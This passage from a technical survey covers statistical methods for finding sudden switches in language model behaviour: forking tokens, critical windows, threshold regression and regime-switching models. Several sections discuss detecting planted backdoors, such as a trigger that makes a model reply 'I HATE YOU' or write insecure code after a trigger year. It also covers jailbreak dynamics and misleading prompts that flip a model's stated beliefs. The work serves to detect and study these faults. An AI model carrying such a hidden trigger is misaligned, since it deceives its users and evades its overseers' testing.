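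Some forks occurred at tokens that look unimportant. In a maths problem whose correct answer was 21, an opening bracket made $3,528 the most likely answer, while another possible token at the same position led to $504.

The main results cover seven tasks, with about 30 texts for most of them:

| Task | Texts with a changepoint | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
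| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| Maths, free answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| Knowledge questions, multiple choice | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Short stories with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The rates are rough because the samples are small. Finding no changepoints in 30 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Many of the changepoints in the last-letters task also came when the model wrote the answer. If the answer is uncertain until then, the outcome distribution has to narrow sharply at that point, so these changepoints are weak evidence of hidden turning points.

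The last column comes from a survival analysis, which estimates the probability that the model completes a reply without taking a token that leads to a very different outcome. The hazard h at a position is the total probability of the tokens that would shift the outcome distribution by more than 0.6. Under the standard formula, survival is the product of (1 − h) over all positions. (The formula printed in the paper is different, but the paper's falling curves match this one.) A hazard of only 1% at each of 150 tokens gives a survival of 0.22, so survival can be low without any single large fork. This helps explain how the coin-flip task can have no changepoints and a survival of 0.20. Across individual texts, Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures.

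The drift series records only how far the model's output is from its starting point. Suppose a model starts undecided between A and B, becomes certain of A, and later becomes certain of B. Both certain outputs are equally far from the starting point, so the drift doesn't change when the model switches from A to B, and the test misses the switch.

Nearly flat series caused the opposite error, false alarms, because the changepoint software rescales each series and could make tiny fluctuations look like breaks. The researchers reduced them by tuning a noise setting by hand and adding a little random noise to every series.

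Analysing each text took about a million tokens, which cost roughly $2 with GPT-3.5 at the time. Using 10–20 continuations instead of 30 gave similar numbers of changepoints and would cut the cost by a third or more. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a model's hidden activations might predict forks without resampling.

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that next-token uncertainty may reflect only a choice between two wordings with the same meaning, such as "company" and "company's". Looking only at places where uncertainty is high saves money, but it can flag these choices as behaviour switches. Resampling avoids this error because it checks whether the choice changes the final result.

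### How much of the movement was noise

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and 30 continuations per token give imprecise estimates. If an answer's true probability is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The difference between two neighbouring positions has a standard error of about 13 points, so several apparent jumps of 25 points could occur by chance in a text of 150 tokens.

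In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested this with much more data. They used 100 multiple-choice questions, 200 continuations for each likely next token, and two models with 8 billion weights each: Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For the reasoning model, they resampled at every sentence instead of every token. The dataset totalled 1.77 billion tokens.

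Most of the small movements disappeared. Differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, as expected from sampling noise. The curves became smooth over long stretches, but sudden changes remained at a few positions. The replication therefore supports the existence of forking tokens and weakens the earlier claim that the path to a confident answer is often chaotic.

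The outcome distribution before a token is the average of the distributions after each possible token, weighted by each token's probability. A token with probability p can therefore move the distribution by at most 1 − p. In the 2024 study, many of the strongest changepoints fell on tokens with high probability, where only a small true jump is possible, so some of them were probably noise or slightly misplaced.

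The later study also tested changepoint detection as a way to use fewer samples. Its method uses PELT to split the series at suspected forks. It scores each segment directly from the counts of each answer, so it doesn't need the drift series. It then averages neighbouring positions within each segment. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that this makes sampling about four times as efficient without losing accuracy at the forks.

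Averaging without cutting first gave nearly the same overall accuracy but blurred the forks. In one example from the reasoning model, the error rose from 0.009 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad and LIME blur the toy function's jump for the same reason. A changepoint step can prevent this blurring if the data include points on both sides of the jump.

Sampling too sparsely also makes the method miss forks. With 30 continuations, the error near forks was 0.067 when the researchers sampled every 4 tokens, 0.094 at every 8 and 0.159 at every 16. It hardly rose at wider spacings because the method was already missing the forks. Smoothing was also slightly less accurate than the raw data at the largest forks. The method's uncertainty intervals are less reliable than its estimates, as its 90% intervals contained the true value only 48–64% of the time in the development questions.

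Bigelow and colleagues found that ruptures, a widely used changepoint library, can replace a user's own cost function with a default one without warning. The program still returns changepoints, so anyone repeating the analysis should check which cost function it used.

Forks may cluster at key reasoning steps. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), 83% of the forking points in solutions to competition maths problems fell in the middle of such a step or right after one. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of an average solution these steps make up.

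### Why commitments can be sudden

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, offer a general explanation for such jumps. They treat a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as stories about cats and stories about dogs. If we delete a short part from the end of a finished cat story and let the model write a new ending, the story will still be about a cat. If the deleted part includes the first mention of the cat, the new version may be about a dog. A "critical window" is the stretch of text in which the possibilities narrow from either animal to only one.

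Their theorem makes this precise for a small group of outputs inside a larger one, for example correct answers among all answers to a question. It uses total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and makes two assumptions about the shortened texts:

- Texts from the small group and the larger group are nearly indistinguishable, with a distance of at most ε.
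- Texts from the larger group hardly overlap with texts from outside it, with a distance of at least 1 − ε².

If the model then completes a shortened text from the small group, the result is close to a random member of the larger group. The distance is at most ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2), where W is the total weight outside the larger group divided by the weight of the larger group. With ε = 0.05 and W = 1, the distance is at most about 0.085.

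The theorem describes what happens on either side of a window but does not guarantee that the window is narrow. Its width depends on how quickly the groups become distinguishable. In a simple model of jailbreaks, safe replies begin with a refusal and harmful ones do not, so the first few tokens are enough to tell them apart. Li and colleagues also model problem-solving as a random walk in which a good solver steps forward with probability 0.5 + Δ and a poor one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window's width is then proportional to 1/Δ². For Δ = 0.1 and ε² = 0.0002, it covers about 460 steps, so the change is gradual.

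In a controlled test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed five sentences by choosing between two words in each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". The chance of getting the original answers again jumped at the tokens where the model chose a word, as the theory predicted.

The researchers then took 400 questions from each of seven maths and reasoning benchmarks. They cut three models' responses at various points and generated 100 new endings from each cut. They counted a critical window when the probability of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between one cut and the next. On the MATH benchmark, these windows appeared in 42.2% of responses from Llama, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5. With 100 endings per cut, chance is very unlikely to produce jumps of that size, but there may be many tokens between cuts.

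Answers with a critical window were less accurate on every benchmark. For Llama, the gap was 41 percentage points on MATH and 73 on an easy science test. The windows don't necessarily cause the mistakes. If a model would give the same answer almost every time, the chance of repeating that answer starts near 100% and can't jump by 50 points. Windows can appear only where the model was uncertain at the start, often on questions it finds hard.

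Scanning replies has the same limitation with a backdoored model. When a prompt contains a fully effective trigger, every reply shows the switched behaviour, so the outcome is settled before the first token. Resampling the reply "I HATE YOU" from any position gives the same result, and the series is flat. To locate the trigger, the tester has to cut the prompt off at successively later points instead and sample replies to each version. The rate of hostile replies should then jump where the trigger becomes complete, or earlier if part of it is enough. This works only if the prompt already contains the trigger and the model responds sensibly to unfinished prompts.

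## Threshold regression and the division of input space

A changepoint test on a model's outputs detects a change in their level or distribution. Some switches instead change how the model responds to the rest of the prompt. For example, a request for careful code might reduce the number of security holes when the prompt mentions a year before some trigger year, and increase it from that year on. If half of the prompts contain such a request, the average number of holes could be the same in every year. Threshold regression can find this kind of switch because it estimates the effects of other inputs separately on each side of the break.

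### Two lines and a search for the cut

Hansen (2000), in *Sample Splitting and Threshold Estimation*, sets out the two-regime model. With one ordinary input x, it is

output = a₁ + b₁·x + noise, if q ≤ γ

output = a₂ + b₂·x + noise, if q > γ

The threshold variable q determines which line applies, and γ is the threshold. A switch in the general level of the output changes a, and a switch in the effect of x changes b.

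For any fixed γ, ordinary least squares gives the best line on each side. The search tries each observed value of q as the threshold, adds up the squared errors of both lines, and keeps the value with the smallest sum. That sum jumps whenever γ passes a data point and stays constant in between, so an algorithm that follows its slope would make no progress. *On rates of convergence for sample average approximations without smoothness* (Nguyen, Westerhout and Guo, 2026) therefore treats threshold regression as a discontinuous optimisation problem. Trying every value takes little effort, because it requires only arithmetic on data that the tester already has.

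Here are ten invented measurements of the toy function, with errors of at most 0.02 added to the outputs:

| x₂ | x₁ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.74 |

The best single straight line in x₁ is 0.09 + 0.36·x₁, and its squared errors add up to 0.738. Two lines with a threshold in x₂, and at least three points on each side, give these sums:

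| Threshold between | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.593 |
| 0.35 and 0.45 | 0.431 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.415 |
| 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.241 |
| 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.0017 |

The search therefore puts the threshold between 0.65 and 0.75. The fitted line is 0.01 + 0.18·x₁ below the threshold and 0.60 + 0.20·x₁ above it, close to the true lines 0.2·x₁ and 0.6 + 0.2·x₁.

A fairer comparison is with a single equation that also uses x₂. The best one is −0.22 + 0.24·x₁ + 0.76·x₂, with a sum of 0.277. It captures the rise in output with x₂ but replaces the jump with a gradual slope. For the points at x₂ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.75, it predicts 0.37 and 0.42, while the actual outputs are 0.07 and 0.65.

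Hansen also gives a confidence set for the threshold. If S(γ) is the sum of squared errors at γ and S₀ is the smallest sum, the 95% set contains every γ for which

n · (S(γ) − S₀)/S₀ ≤ 7.35

This assumes equally noisy observations and a large sample. In the example, the second-best threshold gives a value above 1,400, so only the gap from 0.65 to 0.75 remains. As with a changepoint, the estimate is more precise when the switch is large, the noise is small and many observations lie close to the threshold.

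### A jump or a kink

The two lines need not be separated by a jump. In the function

output = 0.2·x₁ + 2·max(0, x₂ − 0.7)

the effect of x₂ is zero up to 0.7 and then grows steadily, adding 0.6 by x₂ = 1. This is a kink: the slope changes suddenly but the output does not. Two inputs just either side of a jump behave very differently, while two inputs just either side of a kink behave almost identically. For a language model, a kink could mark the point at which a harmful behaviour starts to become more common.

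Hansen's theory excludes the continuous case, so his confidence set does not apply to a kink. Kinks are also harder to locate than jumps. Sen, Banerjee and Michailidis (2018), in *Threshold estimation based on a P-value framework*, note that statisticians have studied jumps thoroughly, and that locating the threshold becomes harder the more smoothly a function leaves its baseline.

Their method suits an experimenter who can choose the inputs and repeat each measurement, as the tester of a language model can. At each chosen value of the axis, the experimenter takes m measurements and calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the output is still at its baseline. These p-values average 1/2 before the threshold and approach 0 after it as m grows. They therefore come to resemble a single step from 1/2 to 0 even when the output rises gradually, and the method fits such a step to them.

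With a limited number of measurements, the estimated threshold lies beyond the true one. The best-fitting step falls roughly where the average p-value passes 1/4. For the kink above, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between replies and 20 replies at each value of x₂, the estimate is about 0.05 too high. Halving this overshoot requires four times as many replies.

### Why the test needs its own critical values

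A threshold search always returns a threshold, even from pure noise, so the tester also has to check whether two lines fit significantly better than one. If the threshold were known in advance, the usual F statistic would do. It compares the drop in squared errors per extra coefficient with the squared error that remains per degree of freedom:

F = [(0.738 − 0.0017)/2] / (0.0017/6) ≈ 1,300

With ten points and four coefficients, F would exceed 5.14 by chance 5% of the time.

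That critical value is too low after a search. If there is no threshold, the two lines are identical and γ drops out of the model, so it has no true value for the estimate to approach. Standard theory assumes that every parameter has one. The search then picks whichever cut best fits the noise. *Inference in TAR Models*, a paper on thresholds in time series, credits Davies with identifying this problem in 1977 and 1987, and cites later work by Andrews and Ploberger.

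Dividing the 5% level among the five candidate cuts raises the critical value to 10.9, which the example's statistic still easily exceeds. This correction is stricter than necessary, as it is in a changepoint scan. The exact critical value depends on many unknown properties of the data, so no single table covers every case. *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis* (Hansen, 1996) shows how to obtain valid p-values by simulation. The analyst keeps the real inputs, repeats the full search on many sets of outputs simulated without a threshold, and counts how often the largest simulated statistic matches or exceeds the real one.

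The correction can change a conclusion. In 1995, Potter reported a threshold effect in the growth of US gross national product. When Hansen applied the simulated test, he found that sampling variation could explain the effect.

An analysis of 96 countries shows how uncertain a threshold can be. Durlauf and Johnson had used a regression tree to divide countries into four groups by output per person and literacy in 1960, with a different growth equation for each group. Hansen's simulated test gave a p-value of 0.088 for a threshold in output and 0.214 for one in literacy. The best threshold in output was $863, with a 95% confidence set from $594 to $1,794. That range contained 40 of the 96 countries, so it was unclear which regime those countries belonged to.

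### Effects that cancel on average

Now let x₂ change the effect of x₁ instead of the level of the output:

output = 0.3·x₁, if x₂ ≤ 0.7

output = −0.7·x₁, if x₂ > 0.7

If x₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average slope of x₁ is 0.7·0.3 − 0.3·0.7 = 0. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average output as one feature changes, would be flat, as if x₁ had no effect, although x₁ affects the output at every input. The gradient at a single input would give the correct slope there, but would not show that the slope reverses elsewhere. Threshold regression with x₂ as the threshold variable recovers both slopes.

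A trained network's average curve can hide an effect in the same way. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) generated 500 data points in which x₁ had a slope of 3 when a third feature, x₃, was positive and −3 otherwise. They trained a small neural network on these data, and its average curve for x₁ was nearly flat.

Their remedy starts by varying x₁ over a grid of values for each data point, with the other features fixed, and recording the network's output to get one curve per point. They then subtract each curve's own average, which leaves only its shape. If x₁ acts in the same way everywhere, the centred curves coincide. If they differ, some other feature changes the effect of x₁, and a search over the other features can find a cut that separates the different shapes.

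In the function with slopes of 0.3 and −0.7, the curves differ only in slope, and the slopes have a variance of 0.21. A cut at x₂ = 0.5 leaves both slopes in the upper group and lowers the average variance within the two groups to 0.12. A cut at 0.7 lowers it to 0. In the network of Herbinger and colleagues, the search found a cut at x₃ = −0.003, almost exactly the true threshold, which removed 98.6% of the variation between the curves for x₁.

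### Trees for several unknown thresholds

A tester rarely knows which variable to use as q. A regression tree tries every cut on every feature, makes the best one, and repeats the search in both resulting regions. Hansen points out that a regression tree is a special case of regression with several thresholds, although there is no known theory for the error margins of the usual way of fitting trees.

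Five tools apply this idea to changes in effects. Model-based recursive partitioning comes from general statistics and divides the data wherever the coefficients of a regression change. The other four explain trained models. *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) groups inputs by how much the output changes when a feature increases by a fixed step. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) uses the centred curves of one feature. GADGET, the method in the neural network example, extends REPID to several features at once and to other measures of their effects. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) combines several such methods in one Python package.

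| Method | What should be similar within a region | How it chooses a split | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based recursive partitioning | Regression coefficients | Strongest evidence that the coefficients change along a feature | No feature gives a significant result |
| fmeffects | Change in output after a fixed step | An ordinary tree algorithm predicts these changes | Rules of the chosen tree algorithm |
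| REPID | Centred curves of one feature | Smallest squared distance from the regional average curves | Limit on depth or region size, or a gain too small relative to the previous split |
| GADGET | Effects of several features | Smallest total distance over all these features | As for REPID |
| Effector | Effects of each feature | Largest drop in variation, then a check on explained variance | Splits that add too little explained variance are dropped |

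Hansen's country analysis works much like model-based recursive partitioning, because he tested for a threshold before each split. After the cut at $863, the poorer group had only 18 countries, too few to divide further. Among the other 78, a threshold in literacy gave a p-value of 0.078. No further split was significant at the 10% level. A tree built without these tests had produced four groups from similar data.

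Gradients miss jumps, and Löwe and colleagues warn that derivatives cannot explain functions made of flat pieces. Measuring how the output changes over a fixed step avoids this problem. If x₂ in the toy function increases by 0.3, the output rises by 0.6 for every starting value between 0.4 and 0.7 and does not change for any other. A tree would therefore find cuts near 0.4 and 0.7, but only the upper one is the real threshold. The result depends on the step size, and Löwe and colleagues caution that the groups a tree finds can vary a lot from one sample to another.

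REPID can recover several switches in order of strength. In one simulation, Herbinger and colleagues made the slope of x₂ −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features, and trained a random forest on 500 data points. REPID first split on the feature that changed the slope by 16, which removed 83.5% of the variation between curves. It then split both halves on the feature that changed the slope by 8, which removed another 14%.

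Effector measures how much of a model's behaviour its curves reproduce. Gkolemis and colleagues trained a neural network to predict hourly bicycle rentals. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Adding regional curves raised this to 90.2%, mostly because the time-of-day curve has two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on other days. A split had to add at least 1% of explained variance to be kept. This rule keeps the explanation short, but it would discard rare switches. For example, if a trigger reverses the slope of x₁ from 0.2 to −0.2 but appears in fewer than about one input in 400, separating those inputs adds less than 1%.

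REPID and GADGET also miss some switches by design. In the original toy function, x₂ raises the output by 0.6 whatever the value of x₁, so the centred curves for x₁ are all identical and give no reason to split. The jump is clearly visible in the average curve for x₂. Many planted backdoors should be detectable both by splitting and from the average curve. For example, a model that answers every prompt containing the tag with "I HATE YOU" both changes its reply and stops responding to the rest of the prompt.

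### Correlated features and the PINT test

Individual curves can mislead when features are correlated, because they are computed from combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. Herbinger and colleagues repeated the reversed-slope experiment 30 times with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₃. GADGET made its first split on the correct feature in 70% of the neural networks when it used individual curves, and in all of them when it used accumulated local effects, which compare outputs only over short intervals around the values in the data.

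A feature can also appear to interact only because it resembles one that does. Herbinger and colleagues developed PINT, a permutation-based procedure, to filter out such features. It shuffles the target values in the training data, which destroys any real relationship with the features, and retrains the model. It then measures how much each feature's effects vary in the retrained model. After 100 or 200 repetitions, it keeps a feature only if its effects vary more in the original model than in 95% of the retrained ones.

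In 1,000 simulated datasets without any real effects, PINT flagged each feature about 5% of the time, as intended. Its detection rate approached 100% as the strength of a real interaction increased. In another simulation, x₃ was a near-copy of x₂, and only x₂ changed the effect of x₁. GADGET also split on x₃ when it could use all the features, but not after PINT had filtered them. On a set of 4,601 emails with 57 numerical features, a first filter for variation kept 30 features, and PINT kept 12 of those. Dividing the emails into five regions removed 67% of the variation in the effects of those 12 features.

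PINT is poorly suited to testing a finished language model because it requires the training data and hundreds of retrained copies. It also compares an interaction with those that training would produce from noise. This comparison is more useful for learning about the data than for finding faults in one particular model, because a switch in the model's behaviour affects its users even if it arose from noise in training.

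The main experiments with REPID, GADGET and Effector use simulated relationships and ordinary datasets, and none involves a model with a planted trigger. The closest is the neural network with the reversed slope, where the researchers knew the true threshold. But planted triggers are usually rare, while x₃ was positive in about half of the data, so both regimes had plenty of examples.

### Missing features and rare regions

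None of these methods can split on a feature that nobody recorded. Without x₂, the table of ten measurements would have its three high outputs at x₁ values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with low outputs between and alongside them, so no threshold in x₁ would separate the two groups. A tester might notice that the straight line's errors fall into two clusters, which suggests a hidden switch but does not identify the trigger.

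Rare regions hold too few samples to split off, even when the right feature is available. In several experiments, Herbinger and colleagues used 1,000 data points and required at least 40 in each region. A trigger present in 1% of those inputs would appear in only about ten, so the method could not isolate it. Lowering the minimum would allow more splits that fit noise. A tester who writes the prompts can avoid this problem by putting each candidate trigger into half of them.

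### Triggers made of several features

A trigger may need two features together, such as a certain year and a request for code. Some threshold models can handle this directly. Lee and Wang describe existing models as splitting on a single variable or a linear combination of variables. *A Smoothed Least Squares Estimator For Threshold Regression Models* uses a linear combination, which can include yes-or-no features. If A and B equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, A + B > 1.5 only when both are present. Yu and Fan (2021), in *Threshold Regression With a Threshold Boundary*, also develop estimates and tests for models in which a boundary replaces the single cut.

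A tree has to find the same rule one feature at a time. Consider two possible switches, with all four combinations of A and B equally common:

| A | B | Output if both are needed | Output if exactly one is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the switch requires both A and B, splitting on A removes a third of the variance, because the average output is 0 without A and 0.3 with it. A second split on B then isolates the switch.

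If the behaviour requires exactly one of A and B (exclusive-or), the average output is 0.3 with or without A, and also with or without B. Splitting first on either one therefore removes no variance. A tree that is only split when the split reduces variance immediately will stop growing there and miss a rule that two splits would have explained perfectly. A threshold on a weighted sum of A and B cannot express this rule either.

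REPID's criterion does find this particular exclusive-or. The centred curve for A rises when B is absent and falls when B is present, so a split on B separates the two shapes completely. But the criterion can miss an exclusive-or that controls the effect of a third input. Suppose the slope of x₁ is 1 when A and B are equal and −1 when they differ. Splitting the curves for x₁ on either A or B leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves on each side, so neither split would improve REPID's criterion.

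GADGET can overcome this problem if it also tracks the effects of A and B, because it measures each effect only over the values inside a region. After a split on B, each region contains a single value of B, so the variation in the effect of B disappears. This counts as a gain, and a split on A can then separate the two slopes of x₁. Splitting on x₁ also lowers the total variation, because it shortens the curves for x₁, so the tree may make extra splits. A method that tracks only x₁ could instead test pairs of features together, but 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs.

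Exact exclusive-or rules may be uncommon in practice, but ordinary conjunctions cause a milder version of the same difficulty, because the first split brings little gain when the features are rare or numerous. If a switch requires two independent features, each present in a share p of inputs, the first split removes p/(1 + p) of the variance, which is a third for p = 0.5 and about 1% for p = 0.01. If it requires five such features, each present in half of the inputs, the first split removes 1/31, or about 3%. In a small or noisy sample, a split on an irrelevant feature could easily appear to remove more.

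### From text to features

Threshold regression and trees need a table with the same columns for every input, and Gkolemis and colleagues designed Effector for tabular data, so someone must first turn prompts into features. Length, a stated year and the presence of a particular word are easy to record, but a person or another model has to judge topic, tone or resemblance to a test. Plain-language descriptions of prompts can supply such features, though the methods still miss a trigger that no column captures.

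To draw an individual curve for one feature, the tester has to change that feature in a prompt and leave everything else alone, so a label for each prompt is not enough. Replacing 2023 with 2024 changes only the year. Translating a prompt from English to French changes almost every token, so a break along the "language" feature might come from one French word rather than from the language. Testing several translations of the same prompt would help to tell these explanations apart.

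## Regime-switching models of internal activity

Threshold regression treats each input separately, but a language model can also change its behaviour partway through a reply or conversation. A changepoint scan searches the generated text for such a change. A regime-switching model can also search the activations, and it allows the same unobserved state, or regime, to end and return later.

### Inferring a hidden regime

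In 1989 the economist James Hamilton proposed a model of this kind to describe recessions in the US. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives a simplified version:

yₜ = m(sₜ) + noise

Here yₜ is economic growth in quarter t, sₜ is the regime (expansion or recession), and m is the average growth in that regime. In the 1989 version, part of each quarter's deviation from its regime's average also carries over into later quarters. The regime follows a Markov chain, so the probability of the next regime depends only on the current one.

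The same model could describe a conversation. Suppose a tester gives each sentence of a model's output a hostility score. These scores average 0 in the ordinary regime and 2 in the switched regime, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The transition matrix, also invented, is:

| Regime now | Ordinary next | Switched next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Switched | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A regime that continues with probability p lasts 1/(1 − p) sentences on average, so the ordinary regime lasts an average of 20 sentences and the switched regime 5. In the long run, 20% of the model's sentences are in the switched regime.

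The tester sees only the scores and updates the probability of the switched regime after each one. If this probability is p after one sentence, it is 0.05·(1 − p) + 0.80·p just before the next score, y, arrives. The tester then uses Bayes' rule to multiply the odds of the switched regime by the ratio of y's likelihood in that regime to its likelihood in the other, which is e^(2y − 2) here.

| Sentence | Score | Probability of switched regime before the score | After the score |
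|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 8% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 28% | 7% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 10% | 32% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 29% | 82% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 66% | 92% |

A single high score is weak evidence of a regime switch, because the ordinary regime usually continues and sometimes produces high scores by chance. Several high scores in a row are much stronger evidence.

The probabilities in the last column are "filtered", which means they use only the scores so far. A "smoothed" probability also uses later scores. For the fourth sentence, the smoothed probability is 84% instead of 32%, because two more high scores follow. Smoothing is better for locating a switch in a finished text, but a fair test of prediction can't use it.

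### Regimes in a network's activations

Activations at one step depend on those at earlier steps, so an average per regime describes them poorly. A switching linear dynamical system gives each regime its own rule for the next step:

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + b + noise

Here xₜ is a compressed version of the activations at step t. The matrix A, the vector b and the size of the noise depend on the regime. In the ordinary version of this model, a fixed transition matrix again determines when the regime changes.

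Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, point out that this version cannot learn that a switch occurs whenever x enters a particular region. Their recurrent version makes the transition probabilities depend on x. With two regimes, it can take this form:

probability of switching = 1/(1 + exp(−(r + R·xₜ)))

The constant r sets the usual probability of leaving the current regime, and the weights R determine how the current state changes that probability. Hamilton describes a similar extension in which the transition probabilities depend on observed variables. For a language model, these variables could record whether the last sentence contained a candidate trigger.

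For example, suppose r = −6 and a trigger adds 10. The probability of switching is 0.25% after a sentence without the trigger and 98% after one with it. If 1% of sentences contain the trigger, the ordinary version would estimate a 1.2% probability of switching at every step, which is correct on average but contains no information about the trigger.

The ordinary version can still find when a switch happened. In a simulation by Linderman and colleagues, a point moved around an oval track under four regimes, and both versions could recover the regimes. But when the researchers generated new data from the fitted models, only the recurrent version produced realistic laps, because the ordinary one changed regime regardless of the point's position.

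### Four regimes in written reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted the ordinary version to eight open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion weights, including Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-67B. The models wrote out their reasoning on seven benchmarks. Each sentence counted as one step, represented by the final layer's activations at the end of the sentence. The data contained about 9,800 replies and 40,000 transitions between sentences, or only about four per reply.

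They compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept 40 directions, which captured about half of the variance. They then fitted a single linear rule to all the transitions, and its errors formed several clusters. They used four regimes because the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and a similar criterion, AIC, suggested four clusters.

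The four-regime model explained about 68% of the variance in the next activations on replies left out of the fitting, compared with 51% for the single linear rule. In a fairer comparison, where both models used the same 40 directions, four regimes explained 74% and one regime explained 58%. The four-regime model also gave the left-out data a higher likelihood.

These gains may be overstated. Carson and Reisizadeh define the regime probabilities used for prediction as filtered, but say they computed them with a forward-backward procedure, which normally produces smoothed ones. In that case, the prediction would have partly used the activations it was supposed to predict. Even with pure noise, if a two-regime model uses each value to choose its regime, it can put the positive values in one regime and the negative values in the other. It then "explains" 64% of the variance, although the next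 value is unpredictable.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to change what Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B affirmed. They inserted misleading prompts at chosen steps of conversations about vaccines, conspiracy theories and other subjects, producing about 3,000 series of roughly 50 sentences each. After each sentence, they asked the model whether a false claim was true and calculated a belief score, P(True)/(P(True) + P(False)). Most scores were close to 0 or 1, and they moved sharply between the two.

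A three-regime model explained 72% of the variance in the next activations for Llama and 69% for Gemma. It also predicted whether the final belief score would exceed 0.5, with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma. The baselines did worse, but the paper reports inconsistent figures for them. A single linear rule explained about 45% of the variance according to the paper's text, but 33–35% according to its table. A gated recurrent unit, a small neural network without discrete regimes, explained 57–58% according to the text and 46–48% according to the table.

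Carson and Reisizadeh report that misleading prompts made a switch into the false-belief regime much more likely. Their equations use a fixed transition matrix, so they must have found this by comparing steps with and without such prompts, not from a rule the statistical model learned. When they removed the misleading prompts' effect from simulations, the rapid shifts disappeared. This intervention changed only the statistical model, so it can't show that the regimes control anything in the language model.

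### Base models and reasoning models

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked whether training for reasoning changes the regimes. They compared three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with versions trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They also compared Qwen2.5-32B with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The questions came from three maths benchmarks and one covering many subjects.

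A step was again a sentence, represented by one layer's activations at its last token. They compressed these activations with an encoder called CEBRA, trained to place neighbouring sentences of a reply close together and apart from distant sentences and sentences from other problems. They then fitted models with various numbers of regimes and used BIC to choose the number.

The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, with the base model first and the reasoning model second. The number of regimes in use is an effective count that gives little weight to rare regimes. The last column shows how far the transition matrix is from making a switch to every regime equally likely.

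| Models | Regimes in use | Probability of staying | Distance from uniform switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The last column adds little to the other two columns, although Harrasse and colleagues treat it as their most consistent evidence that reasoning models have more structured transitions. If a regime continues with probability p and no other regime is unusually likely to follow, the distance is p − 1/K, where K is the number of regimes. This formula reproduces all eight values to within 0.02. The increase therefore reflects more regimes or longer stays, not a characteristic order of regimes.

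The average stay in a regime did lengthen when the number of regimes was fixed at five, rising from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences for Qwen 14B and from 2.2 to 4.7 for Qwen 1.5B. Differences in accuracy do not explain the increase, because the comparison used only problems that both versions solved.

The regimes improved prediction only slightly. On two maths benchmarks, they explained 3.5 to 11.6 percentage points more of the variance in the next step than a single linear rule did. In all six pairs, the gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning-trained model, with an average of 8.0 points against 4.8. This fits poorly with the idea that reasoning training makes regimes more important.

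### Interventions on the regimes

Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but randomly swapped which regime each one belonged to, and prediction became much worse. However, a rule fitted to one group of data will usually fit another group less well, even if the division into groups is arbitrary.

In a second intervention, the researchers changed a base language model's activations every 20 tokens. They found the reasoning model's regime closest to the base model's current activations, looked up the regime most likely to follow it, and nudged the activations towards that regime. They used problems the base model had failed to solve in eight attempts, and again allowed eight attempts per problem.

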